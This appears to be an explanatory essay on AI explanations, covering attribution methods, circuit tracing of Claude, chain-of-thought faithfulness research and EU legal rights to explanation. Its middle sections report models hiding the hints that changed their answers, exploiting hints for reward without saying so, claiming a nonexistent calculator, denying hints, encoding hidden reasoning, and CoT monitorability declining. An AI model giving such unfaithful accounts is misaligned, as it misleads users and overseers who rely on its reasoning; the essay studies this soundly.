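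A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose a model predicts the risk of infection from a patient's temperature alone. Completeness then fixes the attribution:

attribution = prediction for this patient − average prediction

If the patient's predicted risk equals the average, temperature gets a value of zero, even if a slightly higher temperature would raise the predicted risk steeply. If the predicted risk peaks at 39 degrees and then falls, a patient at 39.5 could still have a predicted risk above the average. Temperature would then get a positive value, although a higher temperature would lower the predicted risk.

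The proof generalises this. Without changing how a model behaves near a patient, we can change its predictions for very different patients, and so give the input any attribution we like. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the patient but have the same attribution. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Let the *sensitivity* and *specificity* of their method be its chances of being right about the first and the second behaviour, in the worst case over all possible models. Then

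specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no method of reading the attribution can beat it. The theorem assumes the possible models are flexible enough to vary in this way, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models.

This is consistent with the result for the model that ignores fever. If a model never uses an input, that input's interventional value is zero. But we cannot conclude from a value of zero that the model never uses the input. The cancer study relied on roughly this inference.

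A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether models trained on real data are easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as did simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The networks were fairly small, but the results suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples.

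Giving each input its own number also causes problems when inputs affect a prediction jointly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and shows that attributing the prediction to groups of inputs can avoid it. The fever network is a small example of why this might help, since most of the rise in the probability of B came from having both findings.

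Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what we want to know about the model and then running it enough times to find out. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method would not work for a whole image.

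## What a language model says and what it computes

A language model can describe its own reasoning in fluent English, so someone who wants to know how it reached a diagnosis might simply ask. But the reply is only one of three things that could serve as a process explanation:

- the chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer
- a later account, which it writes when someone asks how it got the answer
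- an internal trace, which researchers piece together from the computation inside the network

The differences between them come from how such a model produces text. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed series of layers, then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. The chain of thought is already in the text when the model writes its answer, so it can affect the answer, while an account written after the answer cannot. Neither has to describe what happened inside the layers, which is the subject of an internal trace.

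Suppose a model reads the fever case and writes, "The fever raises the probability of infection B to 13%," before it answers 73%. The model may have used the 13% to work out its answer, which would make the sentence a step in the process. But it could also have written the same text and got the 73% directly from the question, in which case the sentence made no difference to the answer.

### Tracing an addition

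*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares a model's later account of how it did a simple task with a trace of its internal computation. The task was to add 36 and 59, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly answered 95.

They could not read the method off the model's artificial neurons, because a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated functions. Instead they used a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the neurons with a different set of units called *features*. The features learn to imitate the neurons. Training keeps this quantity small:

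Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + penalty for active features

Here y is the output of a layer's neurons, ŷ is the features' approximation of it, and the sum is over the layers. The penalty keeps most features inactive at any one time, which makes each one easier to interpret. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they could also plot its response to every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99.

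The active features for one prompt form an *attribution graph*. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can follow them back from the answer to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand. Despite its name, an attribution graph is more than an output attribution, because it makes claims about the steps in between.

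For 36 + 59, the graph contains two kinds of path that run in parallel:

- **Size:** features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together these determine the answer, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues showed why the network needs a step like this. Suppose a feature adds up one contribution from each of two numbers and becomes active when the total, f, is positive. Then

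f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that detected sums of 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore cannot get from the two numbers to a general "the sum is 5" feature in one step.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on the others. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Adding 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would predict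 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. When they suppressed the features for the rough size of the numbers, the estimate failed but the last-digit path kept working.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the adding and is not just active while the adding happens.

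### The account Claude gave afterwards

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Children learn this method at school, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers also graphed the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the different wording had not made the model switch methods.

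Claude's account was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 by something like a memorised table. But the account left out the estimate and added a carried 1 that does not appear in the graph. It is a sound justification, since anyone who follows its steps will get 95, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict the model's mistakes. That person might expect the model to forget to carry the 1 and answer 85, as a pupil might. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit is presumably most likely to go wrong when the estimate falls about halfway between two numbers with that last digit.

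Lindsey and colleagues suggested that Claude learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. Nothing in training makes its explanation of how it adds match the method it uses. Unlike REX, Claude may have had no clues about its reasoning to build an explanation from.

People do something similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what would be a sensible reason, so they can be right without having observed the cause.

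A model's later account can be right too. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' tests, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and upper abdominal pain. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned, and those features activated others for its remaining symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the graph contained as an alternative.

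The rationale Claude wrote after its answer also named pre-eclampsia, so it was faithful on the main point. In this case, the process contained an evidence explanation, because the model represented a disease that would account for the findings and used it to choose the next question.

### Hints that change the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced some chains of thought. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude had worked it out. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot compute directly, Claude claimed to be using a calculator it did not have and seems to have guessed. A third problem also required a cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's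 suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to match it. Changing the suggested answer to the square root problem had no such effect.

Researchers can run a version of this test without looking inside a model:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

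The usual measure is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The idea that a language model's explanation may not match its computation goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one of its experiments, the correct option was always in the same position in the example questions at the start of the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

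*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, tested two newer models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Further training to get correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

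In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The five hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A sixth, which moved the target option to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be useful. An AI judge decided whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three other AI judges.

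| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag on the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
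| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. Almost every chain of thought seems to have mentioned the professor's opinion, but the judge classified only about half as relying on it. A model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. The professor hint ranks best for faithfulness if that counts as an acknowledgement, and among the worst if it doesn't.

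The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference may be because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for measuring how faithful chains of thought are in general. Even so, both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed its answer.

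Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The evidence does not establish suppression, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question would not normally repeat everything in the reasoning. But people who see only the final answer will often miss the model's acknowledgement of the hint.

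*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases from earlier research that brevity cannot explain, in which models said they saw no hint in a question although the hint had affected their answer.

A hint test also requires researchers to know in advance what might influence the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness in models' answers to ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked if one river is longer than another and when asked if it is shorter. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that a preference for "yes" helped produce both. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but were still not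 entirely faithful.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought, without further checks, is not enough to explain how a model works. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound reasoning, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes.

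The first of these conditions goes beyond the usual meaning of "faithful". The rule trace for the fever case would fail this condition even though it was accurate, because the reasoning it recorded was poor.

For the second condition, Barez and colleagues proposed replacing a step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that the step was irrelevant. This is a reasonable test, but it can give the wrong result when a model has two ways of reaching the answer, just as removing one match did in the forest fire example.

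Some of their evidence does not depend on hints. For instance, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the written steps would give a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30. The 13 must have come from a computation the model did not write down.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that the hint experiments confuse leaving something out with getting it wrong. A network spreads its computation over many units, so any description in a few sentences has to omit most of it. They took chains of thought from three small models that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests:

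- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% in one.
- They trained the model to forget one written step at a time. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

These results show that many chains of thought that failed the hint test still affected the answer, or reflected something in the model that did. However, a reader may still be unable to tell from the text what determined the answer.

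Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. They reasoned that if a model leaves out a hint only to save space, some of its other attempts should mention it. If c of n attempts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 0.5, and more attempts made little difference when the hint was a tag or a visual mark.

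If each of the 16 attempts had the same chance p of mentioning the hint, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9 would give a p of only about 13%, so someone who reads a single chain of thought would usually find no mention of the hint. The attempts are also separate runs, and a run that mentions the professor may have reached its answer differently from one that does not.

Their most useful finding is that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. Suppose a hint favours option C, and the model writes several arguments for C and chooses C because of them. The arguments are then part of the process that produced the answer. A reader can check whether they are good, but cannot tell from them why the model wrote arguments for C and none for B.

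A chain of thought that omits the main reason for an answer is incomplete, and it can mislead even if everything in it is true, because readers usually expect a list of reasons to include the one that mattered most. If a chain of thought recommends a drug by discussing only the patient's symptoms, but the model would have chosen another drug had its input not included a note from the manufacturer, the omission misleads the physician as much as a false statement would.

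### Steps a model has to write down

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without mentioning it, but this may not hold for harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that we cannot take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, and less as a story about the model's reasoning.

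There is good reason to expect a scratchpad to be informative. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can feed that result back into the first layer and continue. Adding 36 and 59 fits into a single pass, so Claude did not need to write any steps, and its later account could differ from its method without affecting the answer. For a long calculation, a model may have to write down intermediate results that it then uses.

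METR tested this with questions that the models could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this.

This fits with the hint experiments, because most of their hints simply state the answer. It also suggests that a monitor reading chains of thought is more likely to detect a complicated plan than a simple bias. But METR's result is about detecting the use of a clue. A chain of thought could reveal that the model used a clue and still leave out other influences, such as a preference for the first option.

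The written steps also have to be readable. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in their text in a way human readers would not recognise. What a model needs to write down also depends on what it can do without writing, so a result about 2025 models may not hold for later ones. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

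Researchers have also begun to study which of its internal representations a model can put into words, as Gurnee and colleagues did in July 2026. If a model can describe only some of them, an explanation it gives afterward could have gaps even if it drew on the actual computation. For example, Claude might be able to use its estimate that the sum was near 92 but not report it.

### Is the trace the process itself?

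An internal trace does not depend on what the model writes, but it is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and extensions of the work on Neuronpedia, a platform for research on the insides of AI models.

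The main difficulty is that the graph describes a substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a small 18-layer model and found that it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts. When they study a single prompt, they make the outputs match exactly by adding corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Even an exact match does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way. When they made the same change to both, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

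The graphs also do not explain the network's *attention*, which moves information from one token to another. One prompt gave three possible years for the end of the Second World War, and the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for the token after "B", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Hint experiments also use multiple-choice questions. In the cosine problem, the graph showed Claude working backwards from the user's answer, but not why it had attended to that answer.

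Making a graph easier to read can make it less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model an analogy about capital cities, another kind of substitute model showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The main method merged the repeated steps, so this interaction disappeared from its graph. They acknowledged that if the original model works this way, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

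In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic problem that several accounts of a network may fit equally well. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the right output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so we cannot tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

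Changing the network's internal activity, as in the addition case, may not settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues tried this on very small networks trained on logical tasks of this kind, where they could search the possible explanations thoroughly. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm passed tests that involved intervening on the network.

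There is still a fact about what the network did, but summarising the full computation in terms that people understand introduces ambiguity. MYCIN's rules were an obvious level for such a summary, but nobody wrote the steps of a trained network, so researchers have to choose the level themselves. Some rival summaries may be compatible, just as a road map and a river map can both be accurate. It is not yet clear how far the results for tiny networks apply to large language models.

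In the addition case, the interventions are good evidence that both the estimate and the last digit contributed to the answer. The evidence that Claude did not carry the 1 is weaker, because it relies partly on not finding a carrying step in a graph that covers only part of the computation. Still, the interventions count against carrying. If the tens digit had depended on a 1 carried from 6 + 9, shutting down the last-digit path might well have lowered the answer into the eighties, but the model answered 98 in one test and 91 in the other.

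## Which explanation serves users, auditors and the law

The explanation a person needs depends on what they plan to do with it. Someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 does not need to know how Claude added them, but someone who wants to predict when Claude will get a sum wrong does need to know how it adds.

A physician treating a patient mainly needs an evidence explanation. If infection B caused the fever, the patient needs treatment for B, regardless of how the program reached that diagnosis. The physician also needs to know about any alternatives that would be dangerous to miss. In the fever case, infection A still has a probability of 0.345 after the positive test, so a cautious physician might treat both.

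An engineer looking for a bug needs a process explanation. Output attribution can show that a program ignores a test result, but not which rule to fix.

People contesting a decision need different explanations depending on their objection. If they think the data were wrong, they need to know which data the decision depended on. If they think the program used information it should have ignored, they need to know what it did with that information. If they think the rule itself is unfair, they need its justification.

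Deciding whether to rely on advice is harder, because an explanation helps with this only if it tends to be less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose a program is right 75% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. A user finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After a convincing explanation, the odds are

3 × (0.90 / 0.85) = 3.2

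A convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right only from 75% to 76%, so the user has learned almost nothing. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, seeing one would raise the probability to 90%, and seeing an unconvincing one would lower it to 30%. Making explanations more convincing can therefore make them less useful if it mainly improves the explanations of wrong answers.

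### What physicians wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local physicians, from a sample of 149. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). These are some of the average ratings:

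| The program should... | Rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Of the 15 statements in the questionnaire, the one about explanation came first, and the one about never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last. This makes sense if physicians expected explanations to help them notice the program's mistakes. However, the questionnaire did not specify what kind of explanation, so a physician could have agreed with the statement about explanation while thinking of a rule trace, a medical justification, or an account of what was wrong with the patient.

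More than half of the sample were interested enough in medical computing to sign up for a tutorial, though Teach and Shortliffe found no clear differences in requirements between groups of physicians. A larger limitation is that the survey measured what physicians said they wanted, not whether explanations improved their decisions.

### Testing explanations on trainees

Suermondt and Cooper tested this with INSITE, their program that shows which findings affected a Bayesian network's conclusion and how. They used it to explain ALARM, a network of 37 variables for interpreting monitor readings during surgery. The participants were six residents and seven fourth-year medical students with some experience of anaesthesia.

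Each participant assessed 10 short cases. They first wrote down possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered the same questions again. They could use INSITE's explanations for only half of the cases. This gave 65 case readings with explanations and 65 without.

| Change after consulting ALARM | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
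| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |

The differences in new wrong diagnoses (p = 0.03) and in confidence were both statistically significant. An anaesthesiologist judged confidence from the actions participants planned. The p-value for wrong diagnoses somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treated all the readings as independent although each participant contributed five to each group.

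Suermondt and Cooper had chosen cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct, to avoid misleading participants. Anyone who agreed with ALARM was therefore right. The explanations may have helped participants understand the cases, or only persuaded them to agree. Suermondt and Cooper acknowledged that the study could not show whether explanations would help people reject bad advice or give them false confidence in it.

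The last row of the table is more encouraging. It suggests that the explanations made participants more aware of what ALARM left out, even though its diagnoses were right. This awareness might help them when ALARM is wrong. But the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10).

The study also compared INSITE's explanations with no explanations, so it could not show which kind works best. Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three kinds in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, which could give a trace, a justification or an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

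This evidence concerns persuasion, not accuracy. A justification gives a reason to trust a rule in general, but not to think that the program applied the right rules in this case. In the fever case, for example, infection A does often cause fever, but the rule-based program was still wrong to rank A first after a positive test for B. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also do the most harm in those fields.

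### Advice that is sometimes wrong

A simple calculation shows why experiments need to include wrong advice. Suppose people choose between two options with the help of a program that is right in a proportion r of cases. Then

people's accuracy = r × (share of right advice they follow) + (1 − r) × (share of wrong advice they override)

Suppose that without explanations, people follow 80% of a program's right advice and override 40% of its wrong advice. If explanations only make the program more persuasive, people might follow 90% of the right advice but override only 30% of the wrong advice.

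| Program's accuracy | People's accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 50% | 45% |

In the first two rows, people's accuracy improves even though they get worse at catching errors. Suermondt and Cooper's study matches the first row because ALARM was always right. So does the study by Kyrimi and colleagues, who also selected cases that their model got right.

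In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Only some participants received explanations in ordinary language.

Explanations improved people's decision accuracy and their scores for appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. But Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow advice whether or not it was correct. The benefit therefore seems to have come from people following right advice more often, as in the second row of the table, and not from catching more errors.

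The experiment also tested something closer to a process explanation. Some participants could see the system's overall advice along with two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

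Outside the experiment, it may be reasonable to put more trust in advice when two sources agree, because agreement is often a sign of accuracy. It is more worrying that people did not become more cautious when the sources disagreed. The separate assessments may also not be faithful to how the model reached its advice. Mishra and colleagues note that a large model may combine its inputs before it forms any separate assessment, so developers have to obtain these assessments in another way. An assessment based on the photographs alone may then be a good second opinion without being a step towards the overall advice.

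Earlier studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations helped no more than showing the prediction alone. A second review, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

There are exceptions. In one study, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Other research suggests that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation. This favors giving physicians explanations that name something to check. A physician told that "infection B caused the fever" could order a second test for B, but a list of weights for the fever and the first test doesn't suggest that step.

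None of these results shows which kind of explanation is best for deciding whether to rely on advice. Ye and Johnson compared traces with justifications, but they measured acceptance. Mishra and colleagues included wrong advice but did not compare those two kinds of explanation. To settle the question, an experiment would have to compare them and include wrong advice.

### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

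Some people have a legal right to an explanation even if it would not improve their decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, someone subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this information must include.

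A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But according to the Austrian court that heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. If so, that information could not have faithfully explained the assessment behind the refusal.

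The Austrian court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges of data that received the same value

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With the formula and these other scores, she could have checked whether the company had told her the truth. She would have had a detailed process explanation and a way to test its faithfulness.

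The Court of Justice required less detail. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. A company could not avoid this duty by arguing its system was too complicated.

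The judgment suggests that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it enough to comply if CK is told to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a form of output attribution.

So the judgment seems to require something between output attribution and a full process explanation. The words "procedure and principles actually applied" describe a process, but a company may sometimes satisfy them without describing any steps. The words "actually applied" would still exclude some explanations. For example, a company could not calculate the counterfactuals from a second, simpler model if that model gave different results from the one it used on the customer.

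Counterfactuals would not have been enough to settle CK's own case. The Court held that if the actual assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. Telling her that a higher income would have changed the result would not explain why the two assessments conflicted. To understand that, she would need to know how the company had produced the actual assessment.

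### A refused loan

An invented example shows what is at stake. A lender's program refuses a loan if the applicant's debts exceed a limit. The limit is €4,000 for people in certain postcodes and €5,000 for everyone else. An applicant from one of those postcodes owes €4,500, so the program refuses. The lender could give any of these explanations:

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant receives |
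|---|---|
| Output attribution (list) | The decision depended on your debts and your postcode. |
| Output attribution (one counterfactual) | If you owed €500 less, we would have approved the loan. |
| Short process explanation | Because of your postcode, your debt limit was €4,000 instead of €5,000. You owe €4,500, so the program refused the loan. |
| Full process explanation | The program's code, with a record of every operation it performed on your data. |
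| Justification | In our experience, people in your area who owe more than €4,000 often fail to repay. |

An applicant who just wants a loan would probably prefer the counterfactual, because it shows what they would need to change. But it leaves out the postcode. An applicant who learned about the two limits might argue that the lender was discriminating against people in poorer areas, and would then want to see the justification and the data behind it.

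The single counterfactual should not satisfy the judgment, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had used their postcode. The code alone would not satisfy the judgment either, because most applicants could not understand it. The short process explanation probably would. Two counterfactuals, one about the debts and one about the postcode, probably would too on a lenient reading.

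For this program, the choice between those two hardly matters, since someone who knew both counterfactuals could work out most of the rule. It matters much more if the lender uses a neural network. The lender could still run the network with lower debts or a different postcode and report the results, but it might be unable to describe the network's steps in terms an applicant could understand. Under a strict reading that always required an account of the procedure, the lender might then have to switch to a simpler model, which would be close to what Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions.

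The lenient reading seems more likely for credit scores because the judgment suggests counterfactuals, but the judgment leaves the decision to the national court. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial press release about the case, supports a slightly stricter reading, since it adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how. The law could also change. As of August 2026, proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

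### When a person makes the final decision

At many lenders, an employee makes the final decision with the help of a program's recommendation. The GDPR's right may not apply to these decisions, because it concerns only those based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of a decision about them that is based on a high-risk AI system's output, if they consider that the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* notes.

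According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, the duty to explain a decision falls on the organisation that used the output, not the company that built the system. When a loan is refused, for example, the lender has to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

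This is a process explanation of the lender's decision, in which the program's output is only one step. The wording does not clearly require the lender to explain what happened inside the program. There are at least three ways to read it:

- **Narrow:** the applicant learns that the program classified them as high-risk, and that a loan officer checked their payslips, agreed with the program, and refused the loan.
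- **Intermediate:** the applicant also learns that the classification depended mainly on their debts and postcode.
- **Broad:** the applicant also learns that their postcode gave them a lower debt limit.

The intermediate reading seems the most reasonable. If the program's classification largely determined the decision, whatever the classification depended on was presumably one of the decision's main elements. An applicant who learned only that the program had recommended refusal would have little to argue against. The broad reading is harder to support because Article 86 does not mention the system's internal logic. On the intermediate reading, the article requires a process explanation of what the lender did and an output attribution for what the program did.

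The account of what the lender did may also be unfaithful. A loan officer who accepted every recommendation without looking at the file could still write that they had checked the payslips and agreed.

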